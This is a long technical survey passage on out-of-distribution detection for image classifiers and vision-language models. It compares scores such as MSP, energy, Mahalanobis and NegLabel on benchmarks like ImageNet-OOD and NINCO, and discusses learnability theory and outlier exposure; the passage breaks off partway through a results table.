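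| Score | Photos vs. OpenImage-O | Photos vs. ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs. ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

On OpenImage-O, the maximum logit, energy, ViM and ASH beat MSP by 3.0 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the same four scores ranged from slightly worse than MSP to 0.7 points better, and the best of all nine scores beat it by only 0.9 points. Much of the apparent progress since MSP may therefore come from detecting a different image source better.

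The last column shows a more serious problem. If a detector responded only to new classes, it would score a sketch of a zebra, which is a known class, higher than a photograph of something outside the thousand classes. Each of the nine scores did the opposite more often than not, and MSP came closest to chance. The same happened with ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes.

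The two outlier sets in the first two columns also differ in their classes, so style may not explain the entire drop. To control for this, Yang and colleagues measured how far each ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD image was from the most similar ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network that had never trained on ImageNet. Among images at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct (which caps unusually large features) were better at flagging renditions of known classes than at flagging new classes. This is stronger evidence that style matters, though it depends on one network's measure of distance.

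For example, MSP and the three newer scores all initially ranked one photograph of an ostrich above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked it above 95.3% of the outliers. Energy ranked it above only 83.7%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%.

### Detection by untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also tested seven scores on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so a detector that responds only to new classes should get an AUROC of about 50% on any set of images.

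On ImageNet-OOD, the detectors scored about 50%. But they flagged heavily blurred photographs as outliers and rated noisy photographs as more normal than the originals. This is probably because even random filters respond more strongly to sharp edges and noise than to smooth areas, which changes the size of the features and logits. The scores can therefore separate some sets of images without using any information about classes.

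Trained detectors don't necessarily work the same way. The untrained networks tended to rate ImageNet-R images as normal, whereas the trained ones flagged them, so at least some of the sensitivity to style comes from training. The chance-level result on ImageNet-OOD also suggests that the outliers have no simple pixel-level difference from the known images, which is reassuring about the benchmark.

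All 13 trained networks in these experiments learned from ImageNet-1K alone. The effects may differ in size for a backbone such as EVA02-L, which had a far lower FPR@95 than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD. That gain can't come mainly from a difference in image source, because the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images both come from ImageNet. Exposure during pretraining may have contributed.

### Recognising a dataset instead of novelty

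Most of the scores described so far need only images from known classes. Some methods also learn from example outliers, and their developers usually test them on other images from the same outlier dataset. Using different images prevents a detector from scoring well by memorising individual ones, but the detector can still score well by learning what that dataset looks like.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters by fitting each detector in two ways. In the usual test, the detector learned from half of an outlier dataset and was scored on the other half. In the stricter test, it learned from several outlier datasets and was scored on a different one. The experiments covered 11 ImageNet networks with five outlier datasets, and six CIFAR-100 networks with six. The table shows average AUROC.

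| What the detector learned from outliers | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, stricter | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| A linear classifier on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |
| A small neural network on all features | 99.1% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 74.5% |

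In the usual ImageNet test, a linear classifier on all features detects outliers almost perfectly, but it loses about three quarters of its gain when the outlier dataset is one it was not trained on. On CIFAR-100, the same classifier ends up six points worse than a detector trained without outliers.

The reason is geometric. Rescale the features so that they vary equally in all directions, and let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average known image to the average image in outlier dataset $t$. A linear detector measures features along one direction. If it has seen dataset $t$, the best direction is $\Delta_t$, and the two averages are $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$ standard deviations apart. If it has seen only the other datasets, it uses their average direction, which makes an angle $\theta_t$ with $\Delta_t$. The separation is then $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$, so the loss is

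$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

Across 274 combinations of network and input, this formula ranked the measured losses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

The angle depends mainly on whether the detector has information about which known class an image is close to. Suppose the example outliers are plants, and many of them lie near the class "daisy". A detector with this information may learn to treat closeness to "daisy" as a warning sign, which doesn't help it detect outliers that are textures. The cosine averaged 0.91 when the input hid which classes were nearby and 0.42 when the input revealed them. With a separation of 2 and normally distributed scores, AUROC would fall from 92% to 90% at a cosine of 0.91, and to 72% at 0.42.

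Lee and Kang confirmed this by giving a linear detector the distances to all known classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted by size. Sorting kept the same distances but hid which class each one belonged to. On ImageNet, the usual test overstated AUROC by 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 points with sorted distances.

These results raise concern about methods that learn more than a single constant from example outliers. They don't cast doubt on scores such as MSP and Mahalanobis, which use no outliers, and choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set did not measurably inflate results. In their comparison of OOD detection and open-set recognition, Wang and colleagues found that methods trained on example outliers almost solved the standard CIFAR-10 tests but struggled on larger benchmarks. They attributed much of the earlier success to overlap between the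 training and test outliers.

### Does the best detector stay the best?

Even a detector that uses no example outliers may do well only with certain known classes. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors for vision-language models on 17 datasets of known classes, including bird photographs, satellite images and line drawings. With CLIP, every detector accepted at least 89% of outliers as known on its worst dataset.

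The table shows FPR@95 for four of the detectors with CLIP. "Maximum similarity" is the image's highest cosine similarity to any class name. NegLabel also compares each image with thousands of WordNet words that are unlike the class names. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum similarity | 72.7% | 14.5% | 61.5% | 23.5% |
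| MCM | 60.0% | 19.4% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.6% | 18.1% | 37.7% | 0.2% |
| NegLabel | 46.2% | 36.1% | 88.7% | 69.0% |

NegLabel was the best of the four on ImageNet-1K and the worst on the other three datasets. The Mahalanobis score was useless on ImageNet-1K but far ahead of the others on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Someone who chose a detector from the ImageNet-1K results alone would have picked NegLabel, the worst of the four on MNIST digits.

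De la Jara and colleagues trace part of the instability to two kinds of evidence. "Level" is how closely an image matches its best class name, and "sharpness" is how far that match stands out from the others. Maximum similarity measures level, while MCM measures only sharpness, because adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the softmax scores.

The most useful kind of evidence depends on the known classes. With ImageNet's thousand varied classes, a known photograph usually has one clear match, so sharpness works well. When the known classes were 200 bird species, level separated them from the outliers almost perfectly. Maximum similarity accepted only 2% of the outliers, while MCM accepted 23%. NegLabel also depends on its word list, and its selection procedure chose nearly the same words for different datasets. Those words suit ImageNet but provide little useful contrast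 for handwritten digits.

The best detector can also change with the model. De la Jara and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer vision-language models on 13 test settings. Among five detectors that use no outside word list, changing only the model changed which one performed best in seven of those settings.

The kind of pretraining has a similar effect on ordinary classifiers. The Mahalanobis score did best on NINCO with the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried 11 scores on another ViT-B of the same image size, which was pretrained as CLIP and then trained on about 12,000 labelled ImageNet classes. The Mahalanobis score was the worst of the 11 on that model, accepting 57.7% of outliers. A developer who changes the backbone therefore needs to choose the score again.

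Combining several kinds of evidence can reduce the risk. De la Jara and colleagues convert a detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among known images, then use the lowest of the three, so an image must look normal in all three respects to pass. Over five test settings, this cut MCM's average FPR@95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. It also reduced the gap between the best and worst of five basic detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3. It made almost no difference for NegLabel on ImageNet-1K, so its main benefit is protection against choosing a poor detector.

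### New classes or wrong answers?

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should detect. In new-class detection, the goal used so far, the detector should accept every image of a known class, even if the classifier labels it incorrectly. In failure detection, it should accept an image only if the classifier labels it correctly. Under both definitions, it must reject images of new classes, because the classifier has no correct label for them.

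Suppose a classifier labels a foggy photograph of a zebra as "gazelle". A new-class detector should accept the photograph, because zebra is a known class, while a failure detector should reject it. If the classifier labels it "zebra", both should accept it. Failure detection therefore depends only on whether the classifier's label is correct, so there is no need to decide whether fog makes an image out-of-distribution.

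Supporters of failure detection argue that wrong answers cause harm whatever their source. This matters especially for altered images. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 labelled only 22% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch correctly, so a system about to act on its labels would be sensible to reject most sketches. New-class detection is still useful for finding images of classes the classifier should learn next. A misclassified zebra doesn't help with that, because the classifier already has a zebra class.

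The best score depends on whether the task is new-class detection or failure detection. On ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues found that the maximum logit was better than MSP at detecting new classes (80.5% vs. 79.8% AUROC), but worse at detecting failures (84.1% vs. 86.9%). MSP was also the best of all nine scores in the other four failure-detection tests, which included blurred or noisy photographs, sketches and renditions.

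To find out why, they looked separately at correctly classified known images, misclassified known images, and new classes. The maximum logit ranked the new classes almost exactly as MSP did, and it ranked correctly classified images slightly lower. Its advantage came from ranking misclassified known images higher, which improves results on new-class detection but worsens them on failure detection.

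For example, if a classifier gives several breeds similarly high scores for a clear photograph of a dog, the maximum logit is high but the MSP is low, and the predicted breed may well be wrong. MSP therefore roughly measures the chance that a prediction is correct, which is what failure detection needs.

The gain can mislead because AUROC can rise even when a score becomes slightly worse at separating correctly classified images from outliers. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of known images correctly. The correctly classified images score higher than a random outlier 88% of the time, and the misclassified ones do so 48% of the time. The overall AUROC is 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 48% = 80.0%. If a new score changes the two figures to 87% and 60%, AUROC rises to 81.6%.

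This effect alone is unlikely to explain the larger gains on pretrained backbones. For the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, AUROC on NINCO was 87.2% with MSP and 95.0% with the Mahalanobis score. The classifier mislabels about 14% of known images. To account for the whole gain of 7.8 points, these images' chance of outscoring an outlier would have to rise by about 56 points, from at most 44% to nearly 100%. It is much more likely that the Mahalanobis score also separates correctly classified images from new classes better than MSP does.

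## Why do some outliers still look normal to a pretrained model?

Detector scores measure properties that outliers tend to have. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how unusual an image's features are, and MSP measures how confident the classifier is in its label. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue that neither unusual features nor low confidence is the same as belonging to an unknown class. An outlier can have ordinary features, and the classifier can confidently give it a wrong label.

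A small network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of the test images correctly. But with dogs as the outliers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A network can distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have, so training didn't require it to learn how cats differ from dogs.

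Confidence scores have the same problem, since the network computes its logits from the same features. Li and colleagues trained a second network on only automobiles and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks.

A classifier with a thousand classes has to learn many more features than these toy networks, and broad pretraining adds others. This fits pretraining's large gains on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. But some distinctions still go untrained. ImageNet-1K has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals, so telling the two apart doesn't help a classifier on its own task.

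### Uncertainty about the label

Confidence can also be low for reasons unrelated to new classes. Many ImageNet photographs show several known classes at once, and a classifier may reasonably divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and compared them with the outliers in ImageNet-OOD. Scores based on logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%, although a detector should accept all of the ImageNet photographs.

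Several classifiers also made the opposite error. They were as confident on the "striped" images in Textures, which were treated as outliers, as on known images. This example is weaker than the dogs because the stripes often belong to a zebra, a known class, so a confident answer may be correct.

Some researchers try to fix confidence scores by measuring epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the network's weights. One way is to train several networks on the same data and check whether they disagree about a new image. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though just as many classes remain unknown. They tested this on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical approximation of the uncertainty in its last layer. Outlier detection got worse as they added training images, approaching the performance of a single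 network with fixed weights.

### Splitting the error into parts

Li and colleagues then measured how much of the Mahalanobis score's error comes from the features and how much from the way the score uses them:

1. They took the features just before the final layer, for both known images and outliers, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. They call it an oracle because it learns from labelled outliers, which a real detector doesn't have. Its AUROC on new images from the same two groups shows how well the features separate them. The shortfall from 100% is the error from **indistinguishable features**.
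2. They found the directions along which the known images and outliers together vary most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score the highest AUROC. This step also requires the outliers.
3. They computed the ordinary Mahalanobis score, which uses every direction. The difference between this AUROC and the one from step 2 is the error from **irrelevant features**.
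4. Any gap left between step 2 and the oracle has other causes, such as the score's assumption that all classes form clouds of the same shape.

Suppose the ordinary score has an AUROC of 79%, the score with selected directions 90%, and the oracle 92%. Then irrelevant features account for 11 of the ordinary score's 21 points of error, indistinguishable features for 8, and other causes for 2.

In tests on two ResNets and two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, selecting the directions raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the Vision Transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

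A simplified calculation shows why extra directions make detection so much worse. Suppose a network has 768 features and the known images form a single Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in every direction. The outliers form the same cloud, shifted by 3 along one direction. If the detector uses only that direction, the squared distance gives an AUROC of 96.7%. If it uses all 768, the average squared distance is 777 for outliers and 768 for known images. That difference of 9 is small compared with the standard deviation of the known images' squared distances, which is about 39, so AUROC falls to about 56%.

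A real detector can't keep only the useful directions, because which ones are useful depends on the outliers. With a small Vision Transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are designed to discount uninformative directions using known images alone. With Vision Transformers on ImageNet-OOD, they did little better than the ordinary Mahalanobis score and sometimes did worse. Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD.

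### What larger models change

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve models of different sizes. The largest was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, with about 1.1 billion parameters. On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features shrank only slowly as models grew. Even with the largest model, the oracle's error was more than 5%.

A 5% error in AUROC can mean accepting about a quarter of the outliers. This would happen if the oracle's scores formed two bell curves of equal width, one for known images and one for outliers, and the threshold were set at the usual level, which accepts 95% of known images.

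For every model, the best of six standard detection scores had a lower AUROC than the oracle, and selecting the right feature directions recovered much of the difference. So even after scaling, the features don't fully separate the outliers from the known images, and the detectors don't identify which features to use.

### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a linear classifier couldn't completely separate the outliers from the known images. They make a stronger claim, calling the oracle's error irreducible and writing that no feature-based method can detect the outliers it misses. This would be true if an outlier and a known image had identical features, because any score computed from those features would be the same for both.

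If the known images lie in the middle of a feature's range and the outliers lie at both ends, a linear classifier's AUROC is about 50%, because it can treat only high values or only low values as suspicious. Distance from the middle would separate the two groups perfectly, so a nonlinear detector could beat the linear oracle using the same features. Mislabelled images may also account for a little of the error. For example, about 1.3% of the images in ImageNet's validation set are confirmed outliers. If they score like other outliers, they lower even a perfect detector's AUROC by about 0.65 points.

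The 5% also applies to only one backbone. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a detector using EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD, so its error was smaller than the DINOv2 oracle's. EVA02-L may have been trained on some of the test images, which would favor it in this comparison. Still, the result suggests that the limit depends on what a network has learned, and that the photographs contain more information than the network captures.

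Earlier layers of the same network might also hold distinctions that the last layer has lost. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested this in seven kinds of backbone, including CLIP, DINOv2 and Vision Transformers trained with labels. They passed each layer's features directly to the network's own final stage and computed MSP or MCM from the result. With ImageNet-1K as the known data and four common outlier sets, most networks detected outliers best at the last layer. Earlier layers rarely did better, and their small gains varied from network to network.

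Averaging the scores from several layers helped CLIP more. Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the layers automatically, using unlabelled known images and no outliers. For the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, this lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, but results varied by dataset. FPR@95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures and rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a set of scenes. Averaging layers made almost no difference for Vision Transformers trained with labels, because their early layers assigned nearly equal probability to every class and so added little information.

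This is only indirect evidence about what the earlier layers contain. Each network learned its final stage using features from the last layer, so that stage may miss information that an earlier layer represents differently. The outlier sets, which include the heavily contaminated Places dataset, are also poor tests of near-OOD detection. A more direct test would be to train a separate oracle on each layer, using clean outliers that closely resemble known classes.

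The strongest detector missed almost all of the fur seals in NINCO. Yet Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a Vision Transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K labeled 92% of them correctly, so this type of network can learn how fur seals differ from sea lions.

The detector's own backbone had also been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. There are two plausible reasons why it still failed:

- Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K may have merged the features of fur seals and sea lions, since no label in that dataset requires the network to keep them apart. In that case, the remedy is different training.
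- The difference may have survived in a few directions that the Mahalanobis distance buried under hundreds of others. In that case, a better score might be enough.

An oracle trained on features of fur seals and sea lions would show which explanation is right. Neither explanation would mean that the error is irreducible in general.

### Why a better density model need not help

Some detectors estimate the probability density of the known images, $p(x)$, instead of using a classifier. The density is low where images are rare, so these detectors flag low-density images as outliers. Density models trained on CIFAR-10 have failed to flag photographs of house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this problem would remain even with a perfect model, although researchers have often blamed inaccurate ones.

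The trouble is that density depends on how we describe the data. Suppose a factory makes square tiles, and the density of side lengths is 0.3 at 1 cm and 0.6 at 3 cm. Judged by side length, the 1 cm tile is the more unusual one. We could equally describe each tile by its area, which contains exactly the same information. If $f$ converts one description into the other, the densities are related by

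$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

For a side of length $s$, the area is $s^2$ and its derivative is $2s$. Dividing the densities by this derivative gives 0.3/2 = 0.15 at 1 cm² and 0.6/6 = 0.10 at 9 cm². The larger tile is now the more unusual one, although the tiles are the same.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data, a sound detector should classify a point the same way after any continuous, reversible change in how the data is represented. Density-based detectors don't meet this requirement because, under weak assumptions, some reversible change makes the density equal everywhere, so that no point looks unusual, and other changes can produce almost any ranking of the points.

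Typicality tests fail for the same reason. They flag data whose log-density is far from the average, in either direction. This makes sense in high dimensions, where the point of highest density can be unlike nearly every sample. In a standard Gaussian with 10,000 dimensions, almost every sample lies about 100 units from the centre, so the centre is atypical. But if a change of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, every point has the average log-density and the test flags none of them.

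One could object that nobody would choose these contrived descriptions over pixels or pretrained features. Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion is compatible with this objection. They say that density-based detection depends on prior assumptions about the data, which researchers should state explicitly. Their result shows that a good density estimate is not enough, but it does not show that density fails in every representation.

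Li and colleagues show that, with the description held fixed, a worse density model can be a better detector. Suppose known data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and outliers follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the known data gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it gives values far below 0 the same low density as values far above it. Moving the model's centre further left worsens its fit to the known data but raises AUROC towards 92.1%, because only high values then score as outliers, and these outliers tend to be high. For outliers centred at −2, the same change would lower AUROC towards 7.9%.

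Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks: a density model can fit the known data better yet detect outliers less well. The Gaussians behind the Mahalanobis score are a density model. Li and colleagues fitted them to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, then gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The model fitted the known images less well at each step, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD improved throughout. They also trained density models of different sizes on photographs of faces. As the models fitted the faces better, they first got better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as outliers, then worse.

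Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, can also miss outliers. Li and colleagues tested one trained only on ImageNet-1K, flagging images as outliers when the model restored them with large errors. The model often restored pictures from the Textures dataset accurately, so the detector failed badly on them, though it did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

A density model can also be accurate about details that don't matter. Suppose half of the known images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with every breed equally common within its species. A model that tracks breed frequency gives each dog breed a probability of 1 in 2,000 and each cat breed 1 in 20. It therefore rates every dog as a hundred times less likely than every cat, although both animals are known. Someone who wants to detect other animals needs a model of species, and breed frequencies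 can't show that species is the distinction that matters.

### When can detection be learned at all?

These failures raise the question of whether any detector could work in general without seeing outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), approached it through learning theory. In their definition, detection is learnable if some training procedure gets as close as we like to the lowest error its type of model can achieve, given enough known images. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every combination of known data and outliers under consideration. The error of a detector $h$ is

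$$R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are outliers, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the error rate on known images, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the share of outliers the detector accepts.

The first obstacle is that outliers can overlap with known images. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of test images are outliers, and 10% of the outliers are identical to 10% of the known images. Accepting all of these lookalikes adds $0.1\alpha$ to the error, and rejecting them adds $0.1(1-\alpha)$, so accepting is better only when $\alpha$ is below one half. The training images all come from known classes, so they provide no information about $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in cases like this if the model is flexible enough to accept everything or reject everything.

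*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the difficulty remains with AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Suppose half of the known images look like A and half look like B. If all the outliers look like A, the best detector ranks B above A and has an AUROC of 75%. If they all look like B, the same detector has an AUROC of 25%. The training images are the same in both cases, so no training procedure can be best in both. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect a universal detection algorithm. The experiments with selected directions are consistent with this, since the best directions for one outlier set were bad for another.

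Detection can be impossible even when known inputs and outliers don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that this holds even if the number of training images can depend on the data, with no common limit. For example, the known inputs might take a very large number of separate values between 0 and 1, while all the outliers share one other value. The detector can't distinguish an outlier from a known input whose value was missing from the training set. If it accepts values it hasn't seen, it may let every outlier through, and if it rejects them, it may reject many known inputs.

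Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no training procedure can guarantee an error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all data in which inliers and outliers don't overlap. If 10% of inputs are outliers, this bound is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error from accepting everything. The example also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if a sufficiently simple class of models contains a perfect detector. In the example, a perfect detector only has to reject a single value.

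Far-OOD detection is easier than near-OOD detection. If every outlier is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible in-distribution input, a detector can accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example. This detector never accepts an outlier, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all in-distribution inputs.

Fang and colleagues left open in 2022 whether near-OOD detection is possible, and Garov and Chaudhuri found conditions under which it is. The known data and outliers must not overlap, and one of their densities must not change too abruptly. If the density of the known data is smooth, it falls gradually to zero before the outliers begin, so few known inputs lie close to the boundary. A detector can then estimate this density and accept only regions where it is clearly above zero. This is compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's argument, because the density of the known data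 is exactly zero where the outliers lie, and a zero density stays zero under a reversible change of description.

These guarantees are hard to apply to real images. The procedure requires a limit on how abruptly the density can change, which nobody knows for photographs, and it may need an enormous number of examples. The conditions must also hold in the features that the detector uses. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of cats and dogs almost completely overlapped, even though the photographs themselves differ. Giving the detector more photographs of cats without changing that network would not have separated them from the dogs.

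## How much does it help to tell the detector what outliers to expect?

No detector can work for every possible kind of outlier, so developers sometimes give a detector information about which kinds are likely. Researchers call this outlier exposure. The information can be a large collection of example images, a few images of particular classes, or only the names of those classes.

### Ways of training on examples

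In the original version, from 2018, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich trained a classifier to give every known class the same probability when its input is an outlier. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$ out of $K$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

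The first term is the usual loss for known images $x$ with label $y$. The second covers the example outliers $x'$, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. This second term is smallest when all the probabilities equal $1/K$. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has a loss of 4.15, while one that gets 10% for every class has a loss of 2.30. If training succeeds, outliers end up with a low MSP.

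This still represents "none of these" as uncertainty among the known classes, so an unclear photograph of a dog can look like an outlier. Another approach adds an "other" output and trains the classifier to assign the example outliers to it. The detector score is then $1-p_{K+1}(x)$.

If the example outliers have labels, each of their $O$ classes can have its own output. The score is the total probability of the known classes:

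$$S_{\text{OE}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)$$

With $O=1$, this is the same as having a single "other" class.

### Ten images, or ten names

Fort and colleagues tried the version with labelled outliers in 2021, using the Vision Transformer that had reached 96.2% AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. They kept its features fixed and trained a linear classifier with 110 outputs, one for each CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 class. With one image per outlier class, the training set has ten outliers and 50,000 known images. Their formula for balancing the classes then repeats each outlier 500 times, to match the 500 training images in each known class.

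| Example images per outlier class | AUROC, backbone not fine-tuned | AUROC, backbone fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73% | 98.70% |
| 10 | 95.73% | 99.46% |
| 100 | 97.70% | 99.67% |

Ten outlier images in total cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 3.8% to 1.3%. Fine-tuning helped a lot when examples were scarce, probably because it had already gathered the images of each class into compact clusters. It also made the outliers' labels less important. On the bacterial DNA benchmark, ten labelled examples per outlier class raised AUROC from 77% to 86%.

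Fort and colleagues gave CLIP only the names of the outlier classes, with no example images. They compared each image with the names of both the known and the outlier classes, applied softmax, and added up the probabilities of the known classes. This raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 from 69.5% to 94.7%. When the outliers were photographs of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

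All these tests are easier than detecting unknown outliers. The test images are new, but they show classes the detector has been told about, so the task is close to ordinary classification with 110 classes. The detector has to tell a cat from a leopard, but it doesn't need a general way to recognise unfamiliar images. Neither CIFAR dataset has a giraffe class, so an AUROC of 99.46% on one of these tests is little evidence that the detector would reject a giraffe.

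The setting is still realistic for outliers that recur. Fort and colleagues have in mind teams that retrain a model regularly and can add each outlier they discover to the training data. A wildlife survey team whose model keeps mistaking fur seals for sea lions could collect ten photographs of fur seals and probably fix that error.

### When the examples don't match

Li and colleagues tested what happens when new outliers differ from the examples. They trained a small network on two known CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, and an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. They then tested it on the remaining classes. The "other" class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

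They conclude that an "other" class works only if its examples are very similar to the outliers that appear later. This experiment is an extreme case, because training on only four kinds of object gives a network little signal for distinguishing a hamster from a porcupine. A pretrained backbone would represent both in much more detail. However, Lee and Kang found a similar problem with ImageNet networks, where a linear classifier lost about three quarters of its gain when the outliers came from a new dataset.

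Training for uniform predictions on outliers can also make the classifier less accurate on known classes. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using a varied image set called TIN-597 as the outliers. Exposure improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs in TIN-597. But it lowered accuracy on known classes by more than 10% under covariate shift, which was tested with pictures of the same classes from two other collections and with CIFAR-10 images altered by effects such as noise, blur and fog. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images also fell.

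This is probably because the second network learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of images, including unusual pictures of the classes it was trained on. A zebra in fog may look enough like the example outliers that the network no longer labels it correctly.

This loss comes from retraining the classifier, so some forms of outlier exposure can avoid it. A developer can keep the original classifier for labelling images and train a separate detector on its features, or give CLIP the names of expected outliers, which changes no weights. The detector may still reject the foggy zebra, but a person reviewing the image can still see the original classifier's label. The experiment covers only one small network and one value of $\alpha$, so the loss could be larger or smaller with others.

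### Guessing the names in advance

Developers rarely know the names of all the outliers their system will meet, but they can supply a long list of guesses. NegLabel does this for CLIP and similar models. Let $s_k(x)$ be the cosine similarity between an image and the name of known class $k$, and $n_m(x)$ its similarity to the $m$-th name on a list of $M$ guesses, the negative labels. The score is the share of the image's total similarity that falls on known names:

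$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(x)/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{n_m(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, so small differences in similarity matter a lot. Suppose a photograph shows a tayra, a relative of the weasel that is not in ImageNet-1K. Its similarity is 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.29 to "mink", both known classes. If the only negative label is "turnip", with a similarity of 0.20, the known names get more than 99.99% of the total and the image passes as known. If the negative label is "tayra", with a similarity of 0.32, their share falls to

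$$\frac{e^{30}+e^{29}}{e^{30}+e^{29}+e^{32}}\approx 15.6\%$$

The extra name also lowers the scores of known images. An image of a weasel with similarities of 0.32 to "weasel", 0.29 to "mink" and 0.29 to "tayra" scores 95.5%. It would have scored nearly 100% if the extra name had been "turnip" instead of "tayra".

NegLabel chooses its outlier labels from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, keeping those least similar to the known class names. This avoids listing a synonym of a known class as an outlier, but it also tends to exclude words such as "tayra". EOE, a later method, instead prompts a language model with the known classes to generate plausible outliers.

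Rozumnyi and colleagues compared these vocabularies on Fi-ImageNet-1k, which has 655 outliers that people had once mistaken for known classes. They also built their own vocabulary by asking GPT-5.4 to name 20 things that are easy to confuse with each known class but don't belong to it. For "german shepherd", the example in the prompt is "dutch shepherd". After they removed names of known classes, about 19,600 of these "siblings" remained. They also tested an oracle vocabulary of the outliers' 522 correct names, which nobody would have in practice.

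The table shows FPR@95. The first column of figures is the average over eight vision-language models, and the other two are for the weakest and strongest models.

| Extra names | Average of eight models | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% | 87.0% | 71.8% |
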